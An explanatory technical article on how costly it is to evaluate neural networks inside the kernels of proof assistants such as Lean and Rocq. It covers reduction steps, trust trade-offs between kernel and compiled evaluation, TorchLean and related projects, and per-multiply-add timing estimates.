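# The cost of running a large neural network inside a proof assistant's kernel

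## What is a kernel-checked forward pass?

A kernel-checked forward pass is one run of a neural network whose result a proof assistant has certified as a theorem. A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs. Two of the best known are Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). Mathematicians use proof assistants to check proofs too long for a human referee, and software engineers use them to verify programs in which a hidden error would have serious consequences, such as compilers.

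More recently, researchers have started to define neural networks in these systems. The usual tools for proving facts about a network work on an exported copy, so a proof can hold for the copy while the deployed system runs something different, as George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean*. Their framework defines a network once in Lean and uses that definition both to run the network and to prove things about it. Theorems of this kind can be very trustworthy, but they take a long time to check, because the most trusted part of a proof assistant computes slowly and large language models have billions of weights. How long depends on what the theorem claims and which software does the arithmetic.

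### The kernel and its reduction steps

A proof assistant's kernel is the small trusted program that accepts or rejects every proof. Search procedures can build a proof in any way because the result still has to pass the kernel, so most of the proof assistant can be wrong without harm. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to how Lean's kernel works, that kernel is small enough for outsiders to write their own version and check Lean proofs with it.

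The trusted computing base is all the software and hardware that must work correctly for a proof check to be reliable. It includes the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, the operating system and the processor. Kernels do have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of False, which implies every other statement (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026).

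Besides checking reasoning, the kernel computes. It does so by reduction, which means rewriting an expression until no rule applies any more. What remains at the end is the expression's normal form. A single rewriting move is a reduction step, and four kinds matter for a neural network:

- unfolding, which replaces a name by its definition;
- substitution, which applies a function to its arguments;
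- matching, which looks at the form of a value and picks the branch for that form;
- built-in arithmetic, which replaces 2 + 3 by 5 in one move, in Lean's case only for natural numbers.

Reduction yields proofs through a rule that Melquiond (2026), in *Rocq's Conversion and Reduction Engines*, calls the most interesting in Rocq's theory. If two statements have the same normal form, a proof of one is also a proof of the other, so the trivial proof of 2 = 2 also proves 1 + 1 = 2. The kernel can sometimes avoid a full computation. In Melquiond's example, it can recognise that 15! and 15 × 14! are equal by unfolding a definition, although computing either number in Rocq's basic notation would be hopeless. Few such shortcuts are available when a theorem gives a network's output as a plain number, so the kernel has to do the arithmetic.

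Proof by computation turns this rule into a general method. In Melquiond's account it has four steps:

1. Define a function f that returns true or false.
2. Prove, once, that a property P(x) holds whenever f(x) is true.
3. Find a particular y for which P(y) is the wanted statement.
4. Let the kernel evaluate f(y) to true.

*MirrorShard* (2013) describes the gain as replacing several separate proof steps with one lemma and a computation. In *Type Safety via Hoare Logic with Separation and Pure Types* (2026), f is a type checker for programs, and once f is proved sound, no individual program needs its own proof.

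The method can handle very large computations. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) proves that a bilinear algorithm for multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices over the field with two elements needs at least 23 multiplications. Untrusted search programs produced certificates, which are data that let a claim be checked with less computation than establishing it from scratch. Checkers that Tomar had proved sound then verified the certificates. In one version of the proof, Lean's kernel evaluated every check, which took about 530,000 hours of virtual-processor time.

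### A network with two hidden units

A neural network computes with weights, fixed numbers that training has set. It arranges its work in layers. Each unit of a layer starts from a constant, the bias, and adds each of its inputs multiplied by a weight. For unit i the result is

bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

where xⱼ are the inputs, Wᵢⱼ the weights and bᵢ the bias. Between such layers stands a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. A forward pass is one run from input to output. For a language model it is the work for one token, a word or piece of a word.

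This work is measured in multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication followed by one addition. A layer with m inputs and n units has m × n weights and needs one multiply-add for each weight, so the number of weights in a model gives a rough estimate of the computation needed to run it.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is small enough to follow by hand:

```
h₁ = ReLU(1 + 2·x₁ − 1·x₂)
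h₂ = ReLU(−1 − 1·x₁ + 2·x₂)
net(x₁, x₂) = −5 + 3·h₁ + 4·h₂
```

It has six weights and three biases. The theorem is net(3, 1) = 13, and its proof consists of the remark that both sides are equal by computation. To accept it, the kernel has to reduce the left side:

1. It unfolds the name "net" and substitutes 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.
2. In the first hidden unit, 1 + 2·3 gives 7, and 7 − 1·1 gives 6. ReLU leaves 6 as it is.
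3. In the second hidden unit, −1 − 1·3 gives −4, and −4 + 2·1 gives −2. ReLU turns this into 0.
4. In the output unit, −5 + 3·6 gives 13, and 13 + 4·0 gives 13.

The statement is now 13 = 13, which the kernel accepts. (Lean's kernel actually works from the outside in and evaluates the inner sums as needed, but the arithmetic is the same.) The pass took six multiply-adds, two in each hidden unit and two in the output unit, plus two applications of ReLU.

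The number of reduction steps is much larger. Lean's built-in arithmetic covers only natural numbers, and an integer in Lean is a natural number inside one of two wrappers, one for negative numbers and one for the rest. To multiply two integers, the kernel unfolds the definition of integer multiplication, substitutes the two arguments, matches on the wrapper of each, and then multiplies two natural numbers. This takes at least five steps, and addition takes at least five more. ReLU takes three steps, to unfold, substitute and match. By this hand count, six multiply-adds, two ReLUs and two steps for "net" itself take at least 6 × 10 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 68 reduction steps, or more than eleven for each multiply-add. The true figure for Lean is higher because the kernel must also unfold the signs "+" and "·". The number of steps therefore depends a good deal on how the programmer represents the numbers.

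### Four places where the computation can run

The kernel's own step-by-step interpreter is one of four places where a computer can evaluate the same definition.

| Where the computation runs | Example | What it adds to the trusted computing base |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel interpreter | Lean's `decide +kernel` | Nothing beyond the kernel and its library for large numbers |
| Bytecode machine | Rocq's `vm_compute` | A translator into bytecode and the machine that executes it |
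| Native code called by the kernel | Rocq's `native_compute` | A translator into the language OCaml and OCaml's full compiler |
| Separate program | OCaml code extracted from Rocq | The extractor, the compiler and the step that brings the answer back |

In-kernel evaluation computes a value using the kernel's own reduction, so the result is a theorem that requires trusting nothing beyond the kernel. Compiled evaluation runs the same definition as machine code, which is faster but requires trusting the compiler as well. Rocq's bytecode machine falls between the two. An experienced Rocq user in the forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* counts both `vm_compute` and `native_compute` as part of the trusted kernel, which is accurate but makes the kernel much bigger.

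The extra software has caused trouble. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, explain that Coq's kernel evaluates terms rather slowly, so its developers added the two faster engines. Both are complex, and both have had critical bugs. One bug let users prove False by using a data type with more than 255 cases. As of version 8.20, Coq's list of critical bugs has 19 fixed entries under "conversion machines", several of them in integer or floating-point arithmetic. The independent checker that comes with Coq contains neither engine.

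The same forum user adds that most of the bugs were in the primitive number types rather than the engines themselves. Those bugs still matter for a neural network, which would need the primitive types for fast arithmetic. Floating-point numbers require even more trust, because Rocq treats the primitive operations on them as axioms, and the fast engines pass the work to the processor, assuming it follows the IEEE 754 standard.

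Until early 2026, Lean's kernel called compiled code itself. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced that the tactic, an untrusted helper program outside the kernel, would instead run the compiled code and, if the answer is true, add an axiom asserting that answer. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* confirms that each such computation has its own axiom from version 4.29. These proofs require much the same trust as before, but anyone who lists the axioms behind a theorem can now see each place where it relies on compiled code.

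Tomar built the proof twice, once using compiled code and once inside the kernel. The compiled version depends on Lean's three standard axioms and on 4,381,047 further ones, one for each compiled evaluation. The kernel version depends only on the three standard axioms. Tomar also found that the compiled route can fail without any bug in the compiler, because Lean looks up compiled code by name and does not check that it matches the current definition. Using a toy checker and a library left over from an older version of it, Tomar obtained a proof of False that Lean accepted. Tomar fixed this by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of every library, a step that must also be done correctly.

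The option furthest from the kernel is to run the computation as a separate program. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, runs this way. Coq's extractor translates its definition into OCaml, which an ordinary compiler then compiles. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extractor bug that would make CompCert produce wrong code, so the risk may be small. But the output of such a program is not a theorem in the proof assistant unless somebody adds it as an axiom.

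The reason to accept this is speed, since Tomar's compiled checks ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than the kernel. lean-bench's *Compiled code is not the only way Lean evaluates* cautions that the kernel's time per step behaves very differently from that of compiled code, so a user can learn little about the kernel's speed from a benchmark of a compiled network.

### Three kinds of claim

The theorem net(3, 1) = 13 gives the output on one input. It costs one forward pass, and it implies nothing about net(3, 2).

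A bound on a region of inputs holds for every input in the region. For the small network, one such theorem is that the output is at most 26 whenever x₁ lies between 2 and 4 and x₂ between 0 and 2. The kernel could try all nine points if the inputs were whole numbers, but there are infinitely many real inputs, so the usual method carries ranges of values through the layers. Proof by computation then needs a substantial soundness theorem, whereas the one for a single output is almost trivial. George and colleagues give the general form: if a checker returns true for a network, a property and a certificate, then the function that the network computes has the property.

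A property of the whole model holds for every input that the network accepts. For example, the small network's output is never below its bias of −5, because ReLU never returns a negative number and both output weights are positive. Proving this requires no forward pass. But few of the properties that people want from a language model follow from the signs of a few weights. A theorem that no prompt leads a model to reveal a certain piece of information covers far more prompts than any computer could run.

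All of these theorems are about exact integers or reals. The deployed program uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results, so proving such a theorem does not by itself prove anything about the program. George and colleagues explain that Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are opaque to its kernel. Connecting the proof to the deployed program therefore requires either a separate formal model of the rounding or an explicit assumption.

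## Which neural networks have proof assistants evaluated so far?

Researchers have proved many theorems about neural networks in the proof assistants Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. They have also run some networks from definitions written in these systems. Cases in which the kernel itself did a network's arithmetic are much harder to find. TorchLean has the most detailed record of network sizes and running times, but all its timings come from programs running outside the kernel.

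### How TorchLean represents a network

TorchLean turns each model into a graph. Every node is a basic operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and records the shape of its output. TorchLean uses the same graph to run the network, compute its gradients and bound its outputs.

George and colleagues leave the type of number open, so one definition works with several kinds of arithmetic:

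- real numbers, for stating and proving theorems;
- intervals, for bounds that hold on a whole region of inputs;
- IEEE32Exec, a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic written in Lean, including its rounding, infinities and signed zeros;
- Lean's built-in floats, which run at the processor's speed.

The choice of number type determines whether the kernel could do the computation at all. In principle, the kernel can unfold IEEE32Exec, which is an ordinary Lean definition, but it cannot compute with the built-in floats. It cannot compute with real numbers either, because Lean marks definitions such as the integral as noncomputable and does not execute them (*Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization*, 2020).

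TorchLean represents a tensor (an array of numbers) as a function from positions to values. This is convenient for proofs, but repeated updates build up long chains of functions. George and colleagues therefore added an operation that copies the values into an ordinary array. The result represents the same tensor, but computing with it is faster.

### What TorchLean's timings measure

The smallest example is a classifier for 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits, with one linear layer of 64 inputs and 10 outputs, and so 640 weights. The goal is to certify that the predicted digit stays the same when every input may change by up to 0.02. An exported file contains a range for each output. A Lean program checks these ranges and tests whether the predicted digit's lowest possible score is above every other digit's highest possible score. The classifier was right on 349 of 360 test images, and the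 Lean program certified 318. A check took 0.032 milliseconds on average and 0.057 at most. If each check goes through all the weights once, the average speed is about 20 million weights per second.

The second example is a set of 30 problems that George and colleagues took from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. The problems concern fully connected networks for MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. To solve one, a verifier must prove that no input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. Interval bounds solved none of the 30 in 6.05 seconds. CROWN, which bounds each value by linear functions of the input, solved 6 in 22.60 seconds when directed at the property in question. With imported slopes that an outside optimiser had tuned, it took 14.21 seconds but still solved only 6. An optimiser running outside Lean found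 bounds good enough for 13 in about 8 seconds.

George and colleagues call the results from the Lean program "Lean-verified", and they use "checked" to mean that an executable program written in Lean has validated the data. For the MNIST problems, this program used Lean's built-in 64-bit floats, so the kernel cannot have evaluated these checks. The kernel did check a general soundness theorem for interval bounds, which is the second step of proof by computation. Compiled code performed the fourth step, evaluating the checker on actual weights.

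GasStationManager (2025), in *Automated verification of native_decide*, proposes counting a proof that uses `native_decide`, Lean's tactic for compiled evaluation, as verified only if someone finds another proof of the same statement without the tactic. For a check that uses built-in floats, the kernel could not produce that second proof by computation unless someone first restated the check in numbers the kernel can compute with.

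The other TorchLean examples also run outside the kernel. LeanDojo, the project that publishes TorchLean, gives `lake exe` commands for its verifiers. Each command compiles and runs a Lean program.

Exact floating-point behaviour can make even compiled code very slow, as one of these examples shows. It pairs a neural controller, a network that steers a physical system, with a second function whose value must keep falling for the system to be stable. A search looks for states in which this condition fails and adjusts the networks to remove them. With networks of width 100, ten candidate states and one search step, the Python version took about 0.015 seconds, while the TorchLean version took about 1,212 seconds under IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long. The results also differed, with 9 of the 10 candidates violating the condition in Python and 7 in TorchLean.

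The factor of 80,000 compares optimised numerical code with a compiled program that emulates floating-point hardware in software, so it does not measure the kernel's speed. The run includes gradients and weight updates as well as forward passes. The kernel would presumably be slower than the compiled program. If Tomar's ratio of 100 to 1,000 between kernel and compiled times held here, which is far from certain, the controller search would take between 34 hours and two weeks inside the kernel.

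TorchLean also runs much larger kinds of model, including GPT-style language models and image generators. For these, it can run the heavy computation on a graphics processor (GPU). According to LeanDojo's *Example Walkthroughs*, TorchLean's attention operation, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, may call a single optimised GPU routine. Lean proves that the specification of this routine equals ordinary attention, as LeanDojo's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries* describes. TorchLean separately assumes that the GPU code follows the specification. Similarly, according to LeanDojo's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the checks on an imported graph do not prove that it matches the original Python program.

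### Earlier work in Coq and Isabelle

Work on neural networks in proof assistants predates TorchLean. *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)* (2019) cites 2018 work that modelled biological neural networks in Coq, and two student projects on verifying networks. It also cites Bagnall and Stewart's MLCert (2019), which proves generalisation guarantees in Coq. Such a guarantee limits how far a model's error on new data can exceed its error on examples already measured. Measuring that error requires running the network, but an ordinary program can do this and pass the result to the proof.

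Later, Brucker and Stell (2023) built tools for importing feedforward networks into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and proving them safe or correct. Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023) formalised piecewise affine activation functions, the family that includes ReLU, in Coq. In 2025, they and Gummersbach added a verified converter that imports networks into Coq. George and colleagues list all three projects as predecessors of TorchLean. The Isabelle tools and the Coq converter import networks with concrete weights, which an evaluation inside a prover would need. The library of activation functions is useful for proofs about any network and does not require running one.

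Other formalisations need no particular network. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025) proves the universal approximation theorem in Isabelle/HOL. The theorem guarantees that some network approximates a given continuous function as closely as desired, without specifying that network's weights. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) studies logics that turn a desired property into a loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. In its examples, the network is just a function from one list of real numbers to another.

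Chevallier and Whyte (2022), in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, ran verified code alongside a real network. They defined a loss function for rules about movement, such as avoiding an obstacle, and proved in Isabelle that the function and its derivative are correct. Isabelle then translated both into OCaml, and they connected the result to the Python library PyTorch, which ran the network itself. The translation replaced real numbers with floats, so the proofs apply to the running code only up to rounding.

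### Transformers

Several groups have worked on transformers in Lean since 2025, mostly by proving statements that hold for any weights. *Masked Attention Pooling Is Invariant to Padding and Permutation* (2026) uses jax-lean, a library that imports programs written in JAX, a Python framework for numerical computing. For each imported function, the library produces a readable Lean version and a theorem that this version agrees with the imported program on every input of the given shape. The proofs use ideal real arithmetic, so the kernel checks an argument about sums and exponentials without computing any decimal values.

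*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) proves what a transformer with a single attention layer can express on true-or-false inputs, and leaves large trained models to later work. *Power law graph attention* (2026) has Lean proofs for the algebraic core of its results on a new form of attention. The paper lists which part of each result the kernel has checked and says that part should not be treated as evidence for the rest.

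*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* covers larger models. It proves that the formulas for computing gradients are correct for whole architectures, including ViT-Tiny, a small transformer for images. One of its theorems states that the generated code for the gradient of a linear layer means the same as the proved formula, and the proof is that both sides are equal by computation. The kernel does reduce both sides, but it can handle a large layer with little computation because the weight matrix is a variable. The reduction stops at "this matrix times this vector" without a single multiplication, whatever the size of the matrix.

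Lean generates the code from the same data structure that the theorems are about, and a GPU runs it. The best-documented example is an MNIST network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and 10 outputs, which needs 668,672 multiply-adds for a forward pass and reached 97.8% accuracy after training. The kernel checked a proof that 32-bit rounding shifts each of this network's outputs by at most 5,100 if no weight exceeds 0.6 in absolute value. The measured shift was about 0.000016. The bound is far too loose to be useful because it allows for the worst combination of weights within that limit instead of using the trained weights.

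Some proofs do use a transformer's trained weights, but their computation runs in PyTorch. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, with one layer and one attention head, trained to pick the largest of several numbers. It compares 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Jason Gross, its lead author and a developer of Coq, explained the set-up to Filan (2025) in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. A PyTorch function takes the weights and returns a bound, and a pen-and-paper argument shows that the bound is valid for any weights. Gross said that both parts could be done in a proof assistant. That would be proof by computation, with the PyTorch function as the checker and the written argument as its soundness theorem.

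Gross also described the simplest possible proof, which is to run the model on every input. This takes 60 to 90 seconds for a model that finds the largest of four numbers, but for twenty numbers it would take about as much computation as training GPT-4.

### The distance to a billion multiply-adds

None of these projects reports a forward pass of a trained network by the kernel's own reduction. The closest is *An Agentic Formalization for Certified Quantum Neural Network Design* (2026), a Lean library for models that run on quantum computers. Some of its theorems depend on facts about a finite set of quantum operations whose matrix entries contain 1/√2. Lean's kernel cannot decide by computation whether two real numbers are equal, so the library writes these entries exactly as a + b√2, with a and b rational, and the kernel checks each fact by computation. Automatic checks ensure that none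 of the project's 62 main theorems relies on compiled evaluation. These proofs don't run a network, but a forward pass would need the same change of number type.

| Source | What ran | Arithmetic | Reported time | In the kernel, or compiled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George and colleagues | Digits classifier, 64 inputs to 10 outputs | Floating point | 0.032 ms per image | Compiled |
| George and colleagues | MNIST networks, interval bounds | Built-in 64-bit floats | 6.05 s for 30 problems | Compiled |
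| George and colleagues | MNIST networks, CROWN directed at the property | Built-in 64-bit floats | 22.60 s for 30 problems | Compiled |
| George and colleagues | Controller search, width 100 | IEEE32Exec | About 1,212 s | Compiled |
| *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* | MNIST network, 668,672 multiply-adds | 32-bit floats | – | Compiled, on a GPU |
| Filan | One-layer transformer, largest of four numbers | PyTorch floats | 60 to 90 s for all inputs | Compiled, outside any proof assistant |
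| *An Agentic Formalization for Certified Quantum Neural Network Design* | Facts about a finite set of operations, no network | Exact, a + b√2 | – | In the kernel |

The digits checker processes 20 million weights per second. At that rate, a billion weights would take 50 seconds, but the checker runs as compiled code, so its speed is a poor predictor of the kernel's speed.

The lack of an in-kernel example probably reflects what researchers have wanted to prove more than what a kernel can do. With its weights rounded to integers, the digits classifier would need 640 multiply-adds. The two-unit network took about eleven reduction steps per multiply-add, and at that rate the classifier would take at least 7,000 steps, a tiny computation compared with Tomar's matrix-multiplication proof.

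The largest network with a known in-kernel reduction so far is the two-unit example, which has six multiply-adds and whose reduction was calculated by hand. A network with a billion multiply-adds would be about 170 million times as large as that example, 1.6 million times as large as the digits classifier, and about 1,500 times as large as the MNIST network that ran on a GPU.

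## How fast does a proof assistant's kernel do arithmetic?

The time for one multiply-add depends on how the kernel reduces expressions and how the programmer represents numbers. The fastest combination is more than a thousand times faster than the slowest. None of the benchmarks below runs a neural network, but two are similar enough to give an estimate. One is a set of tests for Lean kernels, and the other is a matrix computation that Rocq's kernel carried out as part of a proof. Times are in microseconds (µs, millionths of a second) and nanoseconds (ns, thousandths of a microsecond).

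### The cost of one reduction step in Lean

Lean Kernel Arena is a public benchmark that runs Lean's official kernel and several dozen independent ones on the same suite of proofs. It estimates each kernel's running time by counting the machine instructions executed and dividing by a fixed rate of 6 billion per second, which makes results comparable across machines. A real processor may be faster or slower than that, and spreading work over several processor cores does not reduce a kernel's reported time.

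One of the tests consists almost entirely of reduction. A Church numeral represents the number k as a function that applies another function k times, and multiplying two numerals means nesting one repetition inside the other. In the test, the kernel must confirm that 120 × 121 equals 121 × 120 in this notation, where it can't use its built-in arithmetic. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/church-numerals"*, reaching the normal form takes 120 × 121 = 14,520 substitution steps.

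The official kernel, in version 4.35.0, needs 51.3 milliseconds (ms) for this test. Most of that is start-up time, since Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* lists about 31.8 ms for even the most trivial files. The rest gives the time per step:

```
time spent on reduction:   51.3 ms − 31.8 ms  = 19.5 ms
steps for both sides:      2 × 14,520         = 29,040
time per step:             19.5 ms ÷ 29,040   ≈ 0.67 µs
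instructions per step:     0.67 µs × 6 billion per second ≈ 4,000
```

An older round of the Arena provides a better baseline for checking this estimate, because it included an entry that only parses the file. That entry took 28 ms and the official kernel took 50 ms. The 22 ms difference, divided by 29,040 steps, is 0.76 µs per step. Roughly 0.7 µs per step fits both rounds.

This figure assumes that the kernel reduces both sides completely; if it reduced only one, a step would take about 1.3 µs. The calculation also counts the final comparison of the two sides as part of the reduction steps, which slightly overstates the time per step. The riskiest assumption is that unfolding, matching and built-in arithmetic take about as long as substitution. They may not, and the time for a substitution itself depends on the size of the expression being substituted into. The figure could easily be wrong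 by a factor of two or three when applied to a neural network.

### Steps per multiply-add

The simplest way to write a unit's weighted sum in Lean is a function that walks along two lists:

```
dot (w :: ws) (x :: xs) = w * x + dot ws xs
dot []        []        = 0
```

If all the numbers are natural numbers, the kernel can multiply and add them with its built-in arithmetic. For each weight, it unfolds `dot`, substitutes the lists, matches on each of the two lists, multiplies and adds. That is at least six steps, which at 0.7 µs per step take at least 4.2 µs.

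Weights can be negative, however, and a multiply-add on integers took at least ten steps in the two-unit network. Walking along the lists adds four more, which brings the count to 14. The kernel also has to unfold the signs and the recursion, which could about double the count. This gives a range of 14 to 30 steps, or 10 to 21 µs, per multiply-add.

Floating-point arithmetic takes many more steps if the kernel has to emulate it. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a significand, which holds the significant bits. To multiply two of these numbers, a program multiplies the significands, adds the exponents and rounds the result to the permitted length. *Primitive Floats in Coq* (Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2019) gives a formal definition of this operation, which is slow because it removes the surplus bits of the product one by one. It also records in two flags the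 last bit removed and whether any bit removed before it was a 1, because the rounding depends on both.

A 32-bit float has a significand of 24 bits. The product of two significands has up to 48 bits, so about 24 of them have to go. Removing a bit takes at least six steps: unfolding, substituting, reading the two flags, combining them, and matching on the remaining number. The definition also has to find the length of the product, for which it walks through all the bits at three steps or more for each:

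```
removing surplus bits:     24 × 6 = 144 steps
finding the length:        48 × 3 = 144 steps
one multiplication:        at least 288 steps
```

An addition also has to align its operands and round the result, so about 500 steps for a multiply-add seems realistic. Writing the operation specifically for Lean's kernel might reduce this to about 100 steps, because the kernel can shift a natural number by any number of bits in one built-in step, which removes the loops. An emulated floating-point multiply-add would then take 100 to 500 steps, or 70 to 350 µs.

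Tomar's ratio of kernel time to compiled time, 100 to 1,000, provides a rough check on these estimates. TorchLean's compiled digits classifier takes 50 ns per weight, so by that ratio the kernel would take 5 to 50 µs per weight. The estimate for integers falls within that range.

### Kernels that are fast on proofs

Some of the independent kernels in the Arena are far faster than the official one. The largest test is mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, whose export has 112.1 million lines according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*. The official kernel checks it in 33.7 minutes. The nano-lean kernel, written in Rust, takes 63 seconds, which is 32 times faster. It also gave the correct verdict on all 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs in the suite.

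The same gain probably doesn't apply to arithmetic. If it did, an integer multiply-add would take well under a microsecond. The Arena test most like a neural network layer has the kernel multiply matrices over GF(3), the integers modulo 3, and nano-lean is only 2.2 times faster than the official kernel on it.

| Kernel | mathlib | Church numerals | GF(3) matrix product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, version 4.35.0 | 33.7 min | 51.3 ms | 1.82 s |
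| Official, nightly build of 14 November 2026 | 27.3 min | 52 ms | 2.3 s |
| nano-lean | 63.0 s | 3.4 ms | 0.83 s |
| gruszka | 77.2 s | 9.2 ms | 2.4 s |
| mathgraph | 87.4 s | 1.3 ms | 3.2 s |
| kefir | 5.68 min | 9.9 ms | 0.76 s |

(The last two columns are calculations from the ratios that the Arena publishes, except for the official kernel's own times.)

The kernels' ranking changes completely from one column to the next. Gruszka and mathgraph are more than 20 times faster than the official kernel on mathlib but slower on the matrix product. The newer build of the official kernel is 19% faster than the older one on mathlib but 29% slower on the matrix product.

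A likely reason is that a kernel can check most proofs quickly by skipping unnecessary work. nano-lean is 488 times faster than the official kernel on the "ite-taken-branch" test and 449 times faster on "short-circuit-and". Judging by their names, these tests run faster on a kernel that doesn't evaluate the irrelevant part of an expression. On a test involving projections from a structure, nano-lean is more than 11,000 times faster. A matrix product has hardly any irrelevant parts, because every entry of the result depends on a whole row and a whole column. The same is true of a network layer.

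Faster reduction steps do not seem to be enough either. On the Church numerals, mathgraph takes at most 1.3 ms ÷ 29,040 = 0.045 µs per step, counting all of its start-up time as reduction. That is about 15 times faster than the official kernel, yet mathgraph takes 77% longer for the matrix product. Something other than substitution must take most of the time there, possibly memory, since the official kernel used 3.5 GB for this test. Current evidence supports at most the claim that a better kernel might halve the estimates for Lean.

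### Rocq's engines and number types

Rocq's kernel is also lazy by default. To decide whether two expressions are equal, it first compares them part by part, from right to left. If the comparison fails because they begin with different functions, the kernel uses a heuristic to choose which one to unfold, then tries again. Melquiond explains that users can influence this choice by marking definitions to unfold early, late or never. These shortcuts rarely help with a network's output.

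The bytecode machine and native code both evaluate an expression much as an OCaml program would run, then translate the resulting value back into a Rocq expression in normal form. Functions become OCaml functions, and pattern matching becomes OCaml pattern matching, with an extra branch for symbols that have no known value. For the bytecode machine, Rocq compiles each definition when the user enters it and stores the result so later proofs can reuse it.

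The choice of number type can matter as much as the engine. Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware floating-point computations in Coq*, list the types that Coq has acquired over the years:

- unary numbers (1989), in which 1,000 is a chain of a thousand successors;
- binary numbers (1994), stored as a chain of bits;
- large integers (2006), stored as trees of 31-bit machine integers;
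- 63-bit machine integers (2013);
- 64-bit machine floats (2019).

The last two are primitive types, so the kernel has the processor do the arithmetic instead of unfolding a definition. Before 2019, anyone who needed floats in a proof had to emulate them with pairs of integers. According to Bertholon and colleagues, this emulation was about a thousand times slower than an equivalent OCaml program.

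Adding the primitive floats took 1,815 lines of OCaml and C. Some of the definitions in the floats' axioms were wrong at first. The 2023 talk lists one mistake in the definition of "less than or equal" and another in the function that classifies numbers, where the sign was reversed. The developers have fixed both.

### A multiply-add in Rocq

Bertholon and colleagues tested their floats on a proof that a matrix A is positive definite, meaning that xᵀAx is positive for every nonzero vector x. The proof uses the Cholesky decomposition, which looks for a triangular matrix R with A = RᵀR. An earlier Coq proof showed that if this algorithm succeeds in floating-point arithmetic on a slightly reduced version of A, then A is positive definite. The kernel therefore only has to run the algorithm and check that it succeeds.

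Above the diagonal, the algorithm computes each entry of R as

Rᵢⱼ = (Aᵢⱼ − Σₖ Rₖᵢ Rₖⱼ) / Rᵢᵢ

where k runs from 1 to i − 1. The sum has the same form as the weighted sum in a unit of a neural network. It takes i − 1 multiply-adds, and the entries on the diagonal need a similar sum followed by a square root. Adding up all the entries of an n × n matrix gives (n³ − n)/6 multiply-adds. For the largest matrices in the test, with n = 400, that is (64,000,000 − 400) ÷ 6 = 10,666,600. The 79,800 divisions and 400 square roots are too few to matter.

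Dividing the time for the whole proof by this number gives the time per multiply-add on the test machine, a desktop computer with a 3.6 GHz processor:

| Engine and numbers | Time for n = 400 | Divided by 10,666,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Bytecode, emulated floats | 70.19 s | 6.6 µs |
| Bytecode, primitive floats | 3.18 s | 0.30 µs |
| Native code, emulated floats | 13.56 s | 1.3 µs |
| Native code, primitive floats | 1.12 s | 0.105 µs |

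The same division for n = 200, which takes 1,333,300 multiply-adds, gives 6.5 µs for emulated and 0.31 µs for primitive floats in bytecode. The time per multiply-add therefore barely depends on the size of the matrix, which is some reason to trust it for larger computations. With native code and primitive floats, it falls from 0.135 µs for the smaller matrix to 0.105 µs for the larger one, probably because compiling and loading the code takes a fixed amount of time.

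Even in native code, most of the 0.105 µs that a multiply-add takes is overhead. Bertholon and colleagues stored their matrices as lists, and they report that with primitive floats the kernel spends most of its time handling these lists. To isolate the arithmetic, they ran every multiplication 1,001 times instead of once and measured the extra time, then did the same for additions. In bytecode, the 1,000 extra rounds of multiplication took 125.74 − 3.21 = 122.53 seconds, or 11.5 ns per multiplication. An addition took 11.7 ns. Together they make up 23 ns of the 300 ns that a multiply-add takes in bytecode. In native code the two operations take 26 ns, a quarter of the total.

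A programmer could avoid much of the overhead by using arrays. Rocq had no primitive array type in 2019, but Melquiond's 2026 overview includes arrays with constant-time reads. A dot product written with arrays and native code might take between 26 and 105 ns per multiply-add.

Later work found that primitive floats also speed up complete proofs. In *Enabling Floating-Point Arithmetic in the Coq Proof Assistant*, Martin-Dorel, Melquiond and Roux (2023) moved two existing libraries from emulated to primitive floats, one for inequalities between real expressions and one for inequalities between polynomials, and report a speedup of at least a factor of ten. For the 400 × 400 matrices, the speedup was a factor of 22 in bytecode and 12 in native code.

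Rocq's primitive floats have 64 bits, while most networks run with 32 bits or fewer, so a theorem about a network computed with these floats would assume slightly different rounding from the deployed program's. Reproducing 32-bit results would require an extra rounding after every operation, and Rocq has no primitive 32-bit float type.

### Verified floats in compiled Lean

Lean's kernel has no counterpart to Rocq's primitive floats, but Lean has fast compiled code. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) presents a Lean library for floating-point arithmetic in software. Each of the library's certified routines has a proof that it returns the specified result on every input, including exceptional values such as infinities.

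FloatLib takes 138.6 ns to add two 32-bit floats. MPFR, an established C library for high-precision arithmetic, takes 34.1 ns, and the C emulator SoftFloat takes 22.9 ns. The proofs therefore slow addition by about a factor of four compared with MPFR. If a multiplication takes as long as an addition, a multiply-add takes about 2 × 138.6 = 277 ns in FloatLib and 68 ns in MPFR.

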